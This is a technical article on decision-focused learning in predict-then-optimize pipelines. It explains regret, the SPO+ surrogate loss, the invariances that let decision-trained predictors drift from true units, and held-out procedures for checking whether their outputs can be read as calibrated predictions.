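# When predictors trained for decisions stop being predictions: meaning, reuse and the parallel with learned rewards

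## How a predictor is trained for the decision it feeds

Predict-then-optimize is a common way to make decisions when some relevant information is still unknown. A model predicts the unknown quantities from available data, and an optimization program then finds the decision that would be best if the predictions were correct. A delivery company might predict travel times from the hour, the weather and the traffic, and pass them to a program that finds the quickest route. In inventory planning the unknown is demand, and in portfolio selection it is the return on each asset.

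The standard practice is to fit the model for accuracy and only then use its predictions in the optimization. An alternative is to fit the model so that the final decision comes out well. Its outputs are still called "travel time" or "demand", but they can be far from the actual travel time or demand.

### The pipeline and its regret

Suppose a driver has to choose among three routes, A, B and C, which will take 10, 12 and 20 minutes. The driver does not know these times in advance, but does know the time of day, the weather and recent traffic. These are the features, $x$. A model uses them to predict a cost vector, $\hat c$, with one travel time per route. The true cost vector is $c = (10, 12, 20)$. The feasible region, $S$, is the set of decisions that the constraints allow, which here are the three routes. The solver turns a cost vector into a decision, and $w^*(\hat c)$ is the decision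 in $S$ with the lowest predicted cost. With three routes the solver only has to find the smallest of three numbers, but in a real road network the cost vector has an entry for every stretch of road, and the number of possible routes is enormous.

A decision $w$ is a list of zeros and ones (taking A is $(1, 0, 0)$), so its true cost is $c^\top w$: multiply each cost by the matching entry of the decision and add up. Problems of this form have a linear objective, and most of the theory concerns them. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, a tutorial on the subject, gives the reason. With a linear objective the whole distribution of possible costs affects the best decision only through its mean, so there is one obviously right thing to predict, the expected cost vector given the features. (This fails for other objectives. A shop that must order stock before it knows demand should usually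 order a particular quantile of demand, not the mean.)

Regret measures how much a prediction costs the person who acts on it:

$$\text{regret}(\hat c, c) = c^\top w^*(\hat c) - c^\top w^*(c)$$

The first term is the true cost of the decision made from the prediction, and the second is the true cost of the best decision. Regret is never negative, and it is zero whenever the prediction leads to a decision as good as the best one.

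Two-stage training fits the model for accuracy alone, usually by minimizing the mean squared error between $\hat c$ and $c$, and uses the solver only after training. Decision-focused learning fits the model to lower regret, or a smoother substitute for it, so the training loop includes the solver or an approximation to it. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023), a survey and benchmark of these methods, notes that a perfect prediction always gives zero regret. But no real model is perfect, and an imperfect model with a smaller prediction error can still produce a worse decision.

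The three routes show that a prediction with a much lower mean squared error can still have a higher regret. The prediction $(12.5, 12, 20)$ is off by two and a half minutes on route A and exactly right on the others, so its mean squared error is about 2.1. But it makes B look quicker than A, so the driver takes B and loses 2 minutes. The prediction $(1, 3, 2)$ is an absurd forecast of travel times, with a mean squared error of 162, but it still makes A look quickest, so the driver takes A and the regret is 0.

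### Why training uses a stand-in for regret

Training directly on regret does not work for linear problems, because models such as neural networks learn by gradient descent. This procedure works out how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss, then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it. If the predicted time for A in the example falls from 12.5 to 12.4, the driver still takes B and still loses 2 minutes. That loss stays the same until the prediction for A reaches 12, where regret jumps to 0. Regret is therefore flat almost everywhere, with a gradient of zero, and it has no gradient at the jumps.

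The best-known way around this is the SPO+ loss, which Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, introduced as a convex upper bound on regret:

$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}}(\hat c, c) = \max_{w \in S}\{(c - 2\hat c)^\top w\} + 2\hat c^\top w^*(c) - c^\top w^*(c)$$

The last two terms are twice the predicted cost of the truly best decision, minus its true cost. The maximum picks, from all feasible decisions, the one whose true cost most exceeds twice its predicted cost, which is roughly the decision that combines a high true cost with a low predicted cost. The loss is large when the prediction makes such a decision look attractive compared with the best one.

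With three routes, the SPO+ loss can be computed by hand. For B and for C, the formula gives the true gap to A minus twice the predicted gap. The loss is the larger of the two results, or zero if neither is positive. It is therefore zero once the model predicts that B takes at least 1 minute longer than A and C at least 5 minutes longer, which is half of each true gap. If either predicted gap is smaller, the model is penalized even when it ranks A first.

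The prediction $(12.5, 12, 20)$ has an SPO+ loss of 3, and $(1, 3, 2)$ has a loss of 8 because it puts C only 1 minute above A. Their order by regret is the reverse, which can happen because SPO+ is only a bound on regret. A prediction with a low SPO+ loss can also be inaccurate. Changing the second prediction to $(1, 3, 7)$ reduces its SPO+ loss to zero but leaves its mean squared error at about 110.

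Elmachtoub and Grigas derive the bound by loosening the regret in stages. They first subtract a multiple $\alpha$ of the predicted cost inside a maximum and add the same amount back outside. This doesn't change the value as long as the maximum covers only decisions that are optimal for $\hat c$. Extending the maximum to all of $S$ can only raise the value. They then fix $\alpha$ at 2 and replace the lowest predicted cost with the predicted cost of the truly best decision, and both steps can again only raise the value. The result is convex in $\hat c$, so with a linear model every local minimum of the training problem is also a global minimum.

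The loss also has a usable slope (strictly a subgradient, since the loss has kinks), $2(w^*(c) - w^*(2\hat c - c))$. For the prediction $(12.5, 12, 20)$, the vector $2\hat c - c$ is $(15, 12, 20)$, for which the solver returns B. The update therefore lowers the predicted time for A and raises the one for B by the same amount, even though the prediction of 12 minutes for B was already correct.

Under ideal conditions this distortion disappears. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that the mean cost vector is the unique minimizer of the expected SPO+ loss if the model can be any function, training uses full knowledge of the distribution, and the costs are distributed continuously and symmetrically around a mean that has a single best decision. Least squares gives the same answer. The meaning of the predictions is therefore distorted mostly when, in practice, models are too simple for the data, samples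 are limited or noise is asymmetric.

In their illustration, a driver chooses between two roads that join the same two points. Each road's cost depends nonlinearly on a single feature, but the model fits one straight line per road to 20 observations. Least squares gives lines that follow the data closely but cross in the wrong place, so the driver takes the wrong road for a range of feature values. The lines fitted to minimize regret lead to no wrong choices on the training data, but they "do not remotely approximate the data". Many other pairs of lines would have done as well, provided they crossed where the feature is between 0.8 and 0.9.

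SPO+ is one of many methods, and Mandi and colleagues benchmark eleven. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) presents a newer one, PEAR, which doesn't use a surrogate loss. PEAR computes the gradient of the squared error and filters out the components that are irrelevant to the decision, although those components would have kept the rest of the prediction accurate.

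### What decision training gains

People accept the risk because a model too simple to be accurate everywhere can still be accurate where an error would change the decision, and decision training pushes it toward accuracy in those cases. When the model class can capture the true relation, most of that advantage disappears, and two-stage training may well be better.

Elmachtoub and Grigas tested this on simulated shortest-path problems, using a grid with 40 edges and a linear model with five features. They made the true costs a polynomial function of the features and raised its degree from 1 to 8, so the linear model fit less and less well. At degrees 1 and 2, SPO+ and least squares did about equally well, with least squares slightly ahead on noisy data. At higher degrees, SPO+ generally gave the lowest regret. Only random forests, a much more flexible model, matched it, and only with 5,000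 training cases.

Theoretical results agree. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches for nonlinear costs. It finds that the integrated approach has lower regret when the model is clearly wrong, while fitting first and optimizing afterwards can be better at avoiding large regrets when the model is nearly right. In the transportation experiments of *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026), the solver hedges against prediction error. Training through this solver produced decisions at least as good as those from ordinary SPO+ training, although the predictions were again less accurate.

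Decision-focused training has also been tested in the field, in a maternal health program run with the nonprofit ARMMAN. The program can make only a limited number of live calls to women who might stop listening to its messages. *Decisions and Deployment* (2026) reports that a decision-focused policy for choosing whom to call cut cumulative drops in engagement by 31%, against 10% for a two-stage policy, both relative to a group that received no live calls. An earlier paper on the same application, *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022), found in offline tests that the two-stage model had the smallest prediction error but the decision-focused one made better decisions in every domain. The field result is fairly strong evidence that the gain from decision-focused training can hold outside simulations. It is less direct evidence about routes and costs, because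 the calling problem is a restless bandit (people's states change over time whether or not anyone calls them) and has no linear cost vector.

### Reading the outputs and reusing the predictor

An output has predictive meaning if it estimates the quantity it is named after, in that quantity's units. For example, a 12 under the heading "minutes on route B" should estimate how many minutes route B takes. The numbers in the prediction $(1, 3, 2)$ lack this property, even if the driver chooses good routes by using them.

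Calibration is the part of predictive meaning that is easiest to state exactly. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, explain it with weather forecasts: on the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, it rains 60% of the time. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, state the condition for predictions that are vectors of real numbers, which in the notation used here is

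$$\mathbb{E}[c \mid \hat c = v] = v \quad \text{for every prediction } v \text{ that the model gives.}$$

A model is calibrated if, among all the cases that received the same prediction, the average outcome equals that prediction. A single morning is therefore not enough to judge calibration. If the model outputs $(12.5, 12, 20)$ on a hundred mornings and the routes take 12.5, 12 and 20 minutes on average over those mornings, the model is calibrated for that prediction, even though it led the driver to take a slower route on the morning when A took 10 minutes. If it outputs $(1, 3, 2)$ on a hundred mornings when the routes average 10, 12 and 20 minutes, it is not calibrated for that prediction.

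Calibration is weaker than accuracy. A model that predicts the long-run average times every day is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish a quiet morning from a busy one. Calibration also holds only on average over the whole population, so a calibrated model may still be wrong about rainy mornings, for example.

Tang and colleagues point out that when a decision maker's loss is linear in the outcome, the best way to use calibrated predictions is to act as if they were true. Gopalan and Hu give the example of someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by going without one in the rain. That person should carry it whenever a calibrated forecast gives at least a 10% chance of rain, and someone with different losses can apply a different threshold to the same forecast.

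*Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Liu and Grigas, 2021) proves "calibration" results for SPO+, meaning that a model close to the lowest achievable SPO+ loss is also close to the lowest achievable regret. These results do not imply that the model's predictions are calibrated.

Anyone who takes over a decision-trained predictor needs to know whether its outputs can be taken literally, so that a dispatcher can tell a customer "3 minutes" when the model outputs a 3. They also need to know whether the predictor can be reused, that is, whether it will still lead to good decisions after a road closes, after the company starts to care about fuel as well as time, or after someone installs a faster but cruder solver. Low regret on the original problem does not establish either, because many wrong predictions lead to the same decision as the right one. The same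 problem arises with reward models, which are learned functions that score behavior for a planner or a policy to maximize.

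## Which prediction errors the decision loss cannot see

Some changes to a prediction, called invariances, do not alter the decision and so do not alter the regret. Training on regret provides no signal to correct a prediction that differs from the truth only by an invariance. For linear objectives, these changes can be worked out exactly, and they affect much of what a reader would expect a forecast to get right.

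### Changes of scale

Multiplying every predicted cost by the same positive number $k$ also multiplies the predicted cost of every decision by $k$, so the same decision still has the lowest predicted cost. The driver chooses route A whether the predictions are $(10, 12, 20)$, $(600, 720, 1200)$ or $(0.1, 0.12, 0.2)$. The first is in minutes and the second could be in seconds, but the third has no natural unit. Elmachtoub and Grigas compare this with binary classification, where the predicted class depends only on the sign of a model's score.

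The number $k$ can differ from case to case, so a single conversion factor may not recover the true times. If every output were one tenth of the true time, a dispatcher could discover this from a few measured trips and multiply by ten. But a model could output $(1, 1.2, 2)$ both on a quiet morning, when the routes take 10, 12 and 20 minutes, and on a morning when every route takes twice as long. Its regret would be zero on both mornings, but its outputs would contain no information about congestion.

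One recent method discards the scale deliberately. Wan and Liu (2026), in *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, argue that a predictor for a linear problem should learn the direction of the cost vector and not its length. Their loss, WISE, compares the prediction with the observed cost vector after rescaling the latter to length 1. With unlimited data and an unrestricted model, the best output is

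$$f^*(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[c \mid x]}{\mathbb{E}[\lVert c \rVert \mid x]},$$

the mean cost vector divided by the mean length of the cost vector. If the routes always took exactly 10, 12 and 20 minutes, this would be about $(0.39, 0.47, 0.79)$, and it would be the same if all the times doubled. Wan and Liu prove that this output leads to the best decision on average, and training needs no solver, which makes it much faster. But the output is not in minutes, and because the denominator depends on the features, recovering minutes would take a second model that predicts the denominator.

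Regret depends on the scale of the true costs but not on the scale of the predictions. If everything takes twice as long one morning, a wrong choice loses twice as many minutes. WISE therefore weights each training case by the magnitude of its true cost vector.

### Shifts along equality constraints

Suppose the constraints require $Aw = b$ of every feasible decision $w$. For any vector $v$, adding $A^\top v$ to the prediction gives

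$$(\hat c + A^\top v)^\top w = \hat c^\top w + v^\top A w = \hat c^\top w + v^\top b.$$

The last term does not contain $w$. The predicted cost of every decision changes by the same amount, so their order stays the same.

The driver has to take exactly one route, so the three entries of $w$ add up to 1. Here $A$ is the single row $(1, 1, 1)$, and adding $A^\top v$ to a prediction shifts all three travel times by the same number. The predictions $(10, 12, 20)$, $(110, 112, 120)$ and $(-4, -2, 6)$ are therefore equivalent, although the last one contains negative travel times. This equivalence depends on the entries having to add up to exactly 1. If the driver could also stay at home, with a travel time of zero, she would stay at home under the first prediction and take route A under the last.

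In a road network there is much more room for such shifts. Mandi and colleagues describe the constraints of the shortest-path problem as flow balance: at every junction, as many chosen roads lead in as lead out, except at the start and the destination. This gives one equation per junction, so $v$ has one entry per junction, which is often called its potential. Adding $A^\top v$ changes the predicted time of the road from junction $i$ to junction $j$ by $v_j - v_i$. Raising the potential of one junction by 4, for example, adds 4 minutes to every road into it and takes 4 minutes off every road out of it. Any route through that junction gains 4 minutes and loses them again. Over a whole route all the changes cancel except the difference between the potentials of the destination and the start, which is the same for every route. (Reward shaping in reinforcement learning relies on the same cancellation.)

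The grid in Elmachtoub and Grigas's tests has 25 junctions and 40 roads. Raising all 25 potentials together changes no predicted time, so there are 24 independent ways to change the 40 predicted times without affecting any comparison between routes. Only 16 independent combinations of those times can affect the decision, and none of them is the predicted time of a single road. Each is the difference, for one small square of the grid, between the predicted time of going right then down and that of going down then right.

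### Everything inside a normal cone

Scaling and shifting keep the gaps between routes in proportion. Zero regret does not require even that. The normal cone of a decision $w_j$ is the set of all cost vectors for which $w_j$ is a best decision:

$$N_j = \{c : c^\top w_j \le c^\top w \ \text{ for every } w \in S\}.$$

A linear problem always has a best decision at a vertex (corner) of the feasible region, so one cone per vertex is enough. Liu shows that these cones cover the whole space of cost vectors and meet only at their boundaries. The driver's problem has three cones, one for each route. The cone of route A contains every prediction in which A is no slower than B or C. It includes $(10, 12, 20)$ but also $(10, 90, 11)$, which is 78 minutes too high for B and puts B and C in the wrong order. The grid has 70 routes from corner to corner, so the space of 40 predicted times splits into 70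 cones.

Any prediction inside the cone that contains the true cost vector has zero regret. Liu therefore treats the problem as a kind of classification, in which the model must assign each case to the right cone and some mistakes cause more regret than others.

Mandi and colleagues illustrate this with a knapsack that has room for only one of two items. Overestimating the value of the better item or underestimating the value of the worse one never changes the choice, however large the error.

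More data does not help the decision loss distinguish between predictions in the same cone. Suppose that for given features the costs vary from day to day around a mean $\bar c$. By an identity Liu lists, the expected regret of a prediction $\hat c$ exceeds that of $\bar c$ by exactly $\text{regret}(\hat c, \bar c)$. Every prediction inside the cone of $\bar c$ therefore has the same expected regret as $\bar c$, so even knowing expected regret exactly would not single out the mean.

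The decision loss rules out more prediction errors when the model does not have to predict every cost. In Liu's two-route example, one route always costs 1 and only the other route's cost depends on the features. The solver compares the prediction for the uncertain route with 1, so rescaling or shifting the prediction can change the decision. For the decision to be right, the prediction must be below 1 when the true expected cost is below 1, and above 1 when it is above. If the prediction varies continuously with the features, it must equal 1 where the true expected cost crosses 1, so at that point it is correct and in the right units. Elsewhere it can be any number on the correct side of 1.

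### The all-zero prediction

The prediction $(0, 0, 0)$ lies in every cone. It gives every decision a predicted cost of zero, so they all tie and the solver may return any of them. With the driver's equality constraint, the same is true of $(7, 7, 7)$, which is $(0, 0, 0)$ with 7 added to each entry.

The definition of regret therefore needs a rule for ties. Elmachtoub and Grigas point out that if regret were computed from the best of the tied decisions, a model could predict zero in every case and have no regret. They use the worst of the tied decisions instead, so the zero prediction has a regret of 10 minutes, the difference between A and C.

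The stricter rule can penalize an accurate forecast more than an arbitrary one, as in one of their examples. The decision is a number between $-1/2$ and $1/2$, and its cost per unit follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Predicting the correct mean, 0, gives an expected regret of about 0.8, while an arbitrary prediction of 1 gives about 0.4. The correct prediction does worse only because it leaves all the decisions tied.

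Exact ties are rare, but scale invariance makes predictions near zero a practical concern. Many training procedures penalize large weights to prevent overfitting. If the rest of the objective were regret alone, a linear model could reduce this penalty by shrinking all its predictions toward zero by the same factor. Its regret would not change until the predictions were so small that rounding errors or the solver's tolerance determined the route.

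### The tangent-space theorem

Many real objectives also contain a part that is already known, such as the risk term in a portfolio problem. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, by Lee, Jin and Lee, gives an exact formula for the regret gradient in such problems. The solver minimizes

$$\phi(w) + \hat c^\top w \quad \text{subject to} \quad Aw = b, \ Gw \le h,$$

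where $\phi$ is known and strictly convex, meaning that it curves upward in every direction.

Suppose a company divides its vans among the three routes, so that $w_i$ is now the share of vans on route $i$, and each route slows down by $5w_i$ minutes. The average travel time is then $\sum_i w_i (c_i + 5 w_i)$, so $\phi(w) = 5\sum_i w_i^2$. If the true times on empty roads are 10, 12 and 20 minutes for routes A, B and C, the best plan sends 60% of the vans by A, 40% by B and none by C.

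A constraint is active if the chosen decision is right up against it. Two are active in this plan: the shares must add up to 1, and the share of C cannot fall below zero. Let $J$ be the matrix with the active constraints as its rows, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of $\phi$, which here is 10 times the identity. The theorem states that

$$\nabla_{\hat c}\,\text{regret} = P(\hat c - c), \qquad P = H^{-1} - H^{-1}J^\top (J H^{-1} J^\top)^{-1} J H^{-1}.$$

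The error $\hat c - c$ is the gradient of the squared error, up to a constant factor. The matrix $P$ rescales this error by the curvature of $\phi$ and removes all components of the form $J^\top v$, which are normal (perpendicular) to the active constraints. The result lies in the tangent space, the set of directions in which the decision can move while the active constraints still hold.

The proof uses the chain rule. A small change $d\hat c$ in the prediction changes the decision by $-P\,d\hat c$, so the regret gradient is $-P(\nabla\phi(w) + c)$ at the chosen decision $w$. Because $w$ is optimal for $\hat c$, the vector $\nabla\phi(w) + \hat c$ equals $-J^\top y$ for some vector $y$ of multipliers. Substituting this gives a gradient of $P(\hat c - c) + PJ^\top y$, which equals $P(\hat c - c)$ because $PJ^\top = 0$.

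In the van example, the only direction left is to move vans between A and B. If $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the errors for those two routes, the gradient is

$$\frac{e_A - e_B}{20}\,(1, -1, 0).$$

The prediction $(13, 12, 40)$ is 3 minutes too high for A, right for B and 20 minutes too high for C. A training step on squared error would mainly correct C. The regret gradient is $(0.15, -0.15, 0)$, so a step against it lowers A, raises B by the same amount and leaves C unchanged. If the predictions can change freely, repeated steps lead to $(11.5, 13.5, 40)$. All three numbers are now wrong, but the gap between A and B is the correct 2 minutes, so the plan is the best one and the regret is zero.

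Rescaling the predicted times now changes the decision. Predicting $(20, 24, 40)$, twice the true times, would double the predicted gap between A and B and send 70% of the vans by A. The solver weighs the predicted times against a congestion term in real minutes, so the predicted gap has to be in minutes too.

The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The matrix $H$ is positive definite, so there is a single best decision and it responds smoothly to the prediction.
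- The rows of $J$ are linearly independent, so no active constraint is redundant. (The 25 flow equations of the grid add up to zero, so one of them has to go before this can hold.)
- Every active inequality has a strictly positive multiplier, which means that relaxing it would improve the plan.

Together they guarantee that a small enough change in the prediction leaves the set of active constraints unchanged, so the result is local. With predictions of 13 and 12 for A and B, the prediction for C has no effect as long as it stays above 17.5 minutes. If it falls to 15, some vans go by C, the set of active constraints changes, and the error for C starts to affect the regret. Lee, Jin and Lee measured how often such changes occurred in their benchmarks. Small perturbations of the predicted costs changed the status of 0.30% of the constraints on average in the shortest-path problem and 0.14%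 in the knapsack problem, though they warn that problems with many nearly active constraints may be less stable.

A purely linear objective has no curvature, so it does not satisfy the first assumption. In the van example, the curvature shrinks if congestion adds only half a minute instead of 5, and the best plan for the true times then sends every van by A. The active constraints determine all three shares, leaving no direction in which the plan can change, so $P$ is zero and regret is flat, as it was for the single driver.

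To train on linear problems, Lee, Jin and Lee's method, PEAR, adds a small artificial quadratic term. It can also restore some of the normal component that the theorem removes. Restoring it made little difference in the shortest-path tests. In the knapsack tests on the most nonlinear data, restoring a normal component 5% as long as the tangent component lowered regret from 0.48% to 0.41%, but restoring one 50% as long raised it to 0.65%. Correcting errors that don't affect the current decision can therefore be useful during training, because it may move the prediction to a point where other constraints become active.

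### What SPO+ restores

Practitioners seldom train on regret itself, so in practice their surrogate loss determines which prediction errors go unpenalized. SPO+ penalizes some errors that regret does not. Suppose each predicted time is $s$ times the true time, so that $\hat c = s\,(10, 12, 20)$. The true gaps to A are 2 and 10 minutes and the predicted gaps are $2s$ and $10s$, so the SPO+ loss is the largest of $0$, $2 - 4s$ and $10 - 20s$.

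| $s$ | Prediction | Regret | SPO+ loss | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 10 (worst tie) | 10 | 215 |
| 0.1 | (1, 1.2, 2) | 0 | 8 | 174 |
| 0.25 | (2.5, 3, 5) | 0 | 5 | 121 |
| 0.5 | (5, 6, 10) | 0 | 0 | 54 |
| 1 | (10, 12, 20) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | (100, 120, 200) | 0 | 0 | 17,388 |

Zero and very small predictions now have a high loss. But the loss is zero for every $s$ of at least $1/2$, so on this single case it doesn't distinguish the true times from predictions ten times as long. The threshold is $1/2$ because Elmachtoub and Grigas fixed a factor of 2 when they derived the loss. They describe that factor as controlling the size of the predictions. With a factor of 4, the threshold would be $1/4$.

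SPO+ does not penalize a shift along the equality constraints. Adding $A^\top v$ to the prediction lowers the maximum in the SPO+ formula by $2v^\top b$ and raises the next term by the same amount. The training updates cannot remove such a shift either, because each update follows the difference between two feasible decisions. For the driver, the entries of that difference always add up to zero.

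This affects the gradient algorithm that Elmachtoub and Grigas give for linear models, which typically starts with all weights at zero. On the three-route problem, the predicted times would add up to zero after every step, whatever the traffic. If the true mean times were 10, 12 and 20 minutes, the best prediction the algorithm could approach would be $(-4, -2, 6)$.

Random variation in the costs does more to determine the scale of the prediction. The expected SPO+ loss is lowest when the solver's average decision is the same for $2\hat c - c$ as for $c$. If the costs are symmetric around their mean $\bar c$, then $2\bar c - c$ is the mirror image of $c$ and has the same distribution, so $\hat c = \bar c$ meets this requirement. A prediction that exaggerated the gaps would make A the best route more often for $2\hat c - c$ than for $c$. This reasoning underlies the theorem that, under ideal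 conditions, the conditional mean is the unique minimizer. Two of those conditions are that the costs have a positive probability density at every point of the space and that the feasible region contains more than one decision.

The theorem's condition on the feasible region is too weak to guarantee a unique minimizer. The driver has three decisions to choose from, yet adding the same number to every component of the mean leaves the SPO+ loss unchanged. Liu and Grigas restate the theorem for feasible regions with a non-empty interior, where decisions can vary in every direction. Equality constraints rule this out, so the stricter version does not cover route choice, a portfolio whose weights must add up to 1, or the shortest-path problem on which Elmachtoub and Grigas tested the loss. Applying the theorem only to the directions that the constraints allow gives a weaker result, that any minimizer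 is the mean plus some shift $A^\top v$. The predicted differences between routes are then correct in minutes, but the overall level is arbitrary.

The conditions on the distribution also fail easily. Travel times cannot be negative, so their density is not positive everywhere, and occasional traffic jams make them asymmetric. Failing a condition does not prove that SPO+ will go wrong, but Elmachtoub and Grigas construct an asymmetric example in which it does. The decision maker can take or leave each of two items. Each costs 2 on average, so the best decision is to leave both. In a quarter of cases, both items cost about 9. In the rest, each costs about 1 or $-1$, and each item's cost is negative, making it worth taking, in half of all cases. The unique minimizer of the expected SPO+ loss is $(0, 0)$, the prediction under which all decisions tie. This prediction reflects how often each decision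 is best and gives too little weight to the rare large costs.

### What a limited model trades away

The theorem about SPO+ also requires that the model can be any function of the features. Applications break this condition most often, and the resulting errors differ from those caused by an invariance. Under an invariance, accurate and inaccurate predictions lead to the same decision, so the model could be accurate without making worse decisions. But a model that is too simple for the data may be unable to both match the true costs and choose well, in which case improving its decisions makes its predictions less accurate.

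Suppose a driver chooses between two routes, and traffic is at level 0, 1 or 2. Route A takes 8, 11 and 20 minutes at these levels, and route B always takes 12, so A is faster at levels 0 and 1. A model fits a straight line to each route's times. Least squares predicts 7, 13 and 19 minutes for A and 12 for B, with a mean squared error of 1 across both routes. At level 1 the model wrongly predicts that B is faster, so the driver takes B and loses a minute.

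The most accurate pair of lines with no regret lowers A by half a minute and raises B by half a minute, so that they meet at level 1 (plus a tiny shift to break the tie in A's favor). Its mean squared error is 1.25. Straight lines cannot give the right decisions without the extra 0.25. A model that predicts 0, 1 and 2 minutes for A and 1.5 for B also has zero regret, but its mean squared error is about 136, and nearly all of that error is unnecessary for making the right decisions.

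Zero SPO+ loss requires slightly more than correct choices. For the loss to be zero at all three levels, the predictions must make A at least half a minute faster than B at level 1. The most accurate pair of lines that meets this condition has a mean squared error of about 1.56.

If the model could fit a curve, least squares would reproduce all the times exactly, and good decisions would no longer require less accurate predictions. The absurd forecast would still have zero regret. A richer model class therefore removes the trade-off but leaves the invariances. It also removes most of the advantage of decision training. Liu's explanation is that turning predictions into decisions discards much of the information in the data, which slows learning when the model class contains the truth.

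Elmachtoub and Grigas's two-road example shows both effects. Because the lines had to be straight, moving their crossing point made them somewhat less accurate, but they did not need to be so far from the data. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest combining the decision loss with squared error, which would favor pairs of lines closer to the data.

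## Checking whether the outputs can be read as predictions

The invariances of a decision loss determine which errors it can leave in place, but a particular model may have many of these errors or none. Its regret is the same either way, so checking for them requires comparing its outputs with the actual costs on held-out data (cases not used in training).

### A procedure for held-out data

The comparison requires the true value of every entry in the cost vector, including entries for options that nobody chose. A company that records only the trips its drivers made has no times for the other routes. Its records are also a biased sample, because the solver tends to pick routes whose times the model underestimated.

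It helps to run the same steps on a second model trained for accuracy on the same data. Noise and overfitting distort that model's outputs too, so a flaw that both models share is not evidence that decision training caused it.

1. Compare the average prediction with the average outcome for each component. If the model gives route A 1 minute on average and the route takes 10, the output is not in minutes.
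2. Regress the outcomes on the predictions, fitting $c_i \approx a + b\,\hat c_i$ for each component $i$. A calibrated model has an intercept $a$ of 0 and a slope $b$ of 1. The direction matters. Regressing predictions on outcomes gives a slope below 1 even for an ideal forecast, because outcomes also vary for reasons that no forecast can capture. A straight line can hide a curve, so it is worth sorting the cases by prediction, cutting them into ten groups and comparing the two averages in each.
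3. Repeat both steps within groups that matter for the decision, such as rainy mornings, near-ties between the two best routes, and components that the solver chose or rejected. The groups should depend only on information available before the outcome. Sorting by the outcome itself makes even an ideal forecast look too low on the slowest mornings.
4. Compare rankings and gaps. Within each case, rank the options by predicted and by true cost, then regress the true differences between options on the predicted ones. In a road network the options should be whole routes, because a shift along the flow constraints can scramble the order of single roads without affecting any route.
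5. Retrain with several random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training data. Count how often the retrained models make the same decision, and measure how far apart their outputs are when they do.

The third step catches errors that the first two miss. Suppose quiet and busy mornings are equally common, and the model outputs $(1, 1.2, 2)$ on both, although every route takes twice as long on busy ones. The prediction for each route never varies, so no slope can be fitted for any single route. Pooling the three routes gives a conversion that looks perfect, because the average times in minutes are exactly 15 times the outputs. But the converted forecast of 15 minutes for route A is 5 minutes too high on every quiet morning and 5 minutes too low on every busy one. Splitting the cases by traffic reveals these errors.

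Near-ties are worth grouping separately because decision training may make a model more accurate there and less accurate elsewhere. In Liu's two-route example, the best route changes where the feature is about 1. The least-squares line fits the data much better overall but puts the change at about 4.

Agreement between seeds is weaker evidence than disagreement. If models make the same decisions with very different outputs, training did not determine the outputs, and they should not be read literally. But models can also produce the same wrong outputs. Models trained with WISE would agree on outputs without units, and linear models trained with SPO+ from zero weights would agree on travel times that add up to zero.

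| Finding | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Slope near 1, intercept far from 0 | The level is wrong, but changes in the output are in the right units |
| Intercept near 0, the same slope other than 1 for all components | All outputs share one wrong scale |
| Different slopes for different components | No single conversion factor exists |
| Slope between 0 and 1 | The outputs vary too much, through inflation or noise (the accuracy-trained model helps to tell which) |
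| Slope near 0 | The output carries little information about that cost |
| Negative slope | Higher outputs go with lower costs on average, even if the decisions are good |
| Right overall, wrong within groups | The scale or level changes with the features |
| Chosen options look too good and rejected ones too bad | The outputs exaggerate the gap that produces the decision |
| Right gaps between options, wrong levels | The outputs contain a shift that the constraints hide |

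Standard errors need to account for the traffic that the routes share each morning. A hundred mornings with three routes each provide closer to a hundred independent observations than three hundred.

### Distortions in published experiments

*TaskMet* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared training on squared error alone with training on the decision loss alone. It used three problems from *Decision-Focused Learning without Differentiable Optimization* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) and ran each method 50 times. Decision quality is 0 for random predictions and 1 for perfect ones.

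| Problem | Decision quality, accuracy training | Decision quality, decision training | Squared error, accuracy training | Squared error, decision training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of 50 resources | −0.96 | 0.61 | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Advertising budget | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.000432 | 0.00717 |
| Stock portfolio | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.000403 | about 0.8 |

In the budget problem, the model predicts how likely each of ten users is to click on an advertisement on each of five websites, and the solver picks two websites. Decision training greatly improved the choice of websites but made the squared error about 17 times larger. The typical error in a click probability rose from about 2 to about 8.5 percentage points.

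In the portfolio problem, decision training raised the squared error about 2,000-fold and made the decisions worse. This result may depend on details of training, since Shah and colleagues found a small gain from decision training on the same problem (0.35 against 0.32).

In the first problem, the outputs fail the check even though the squared error rose by only a quarter. Each resource has a feature $x$ between −1 and 1 and a true value of $10x^3 - 6.5x$, and the model can fit only a straight line. The least-squares line has a slope of −0.5, so the solver picks a resource with $x$ near −1, where the true value is lowest. Any upward-sloping line leads the solver to the best resources, near $x = 1$, but it gets the direction of the average trend wrong, so regressing true values on its outputs gives a negative slope.

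Squared error alone does not show which of these patterns is present. *Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline* (Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe, 2018) examined the individual predictions in a larger, synthetic version of the budget problem, with 100 advertising channels and 500 customers. With a one-layer network and a budget of ten channels, decision training raised the expected number of customers reached from about 46 to about 73. The squared error was again about 17 times larger, and the predicted probabilities for individual customers looked nothing like the true ones.

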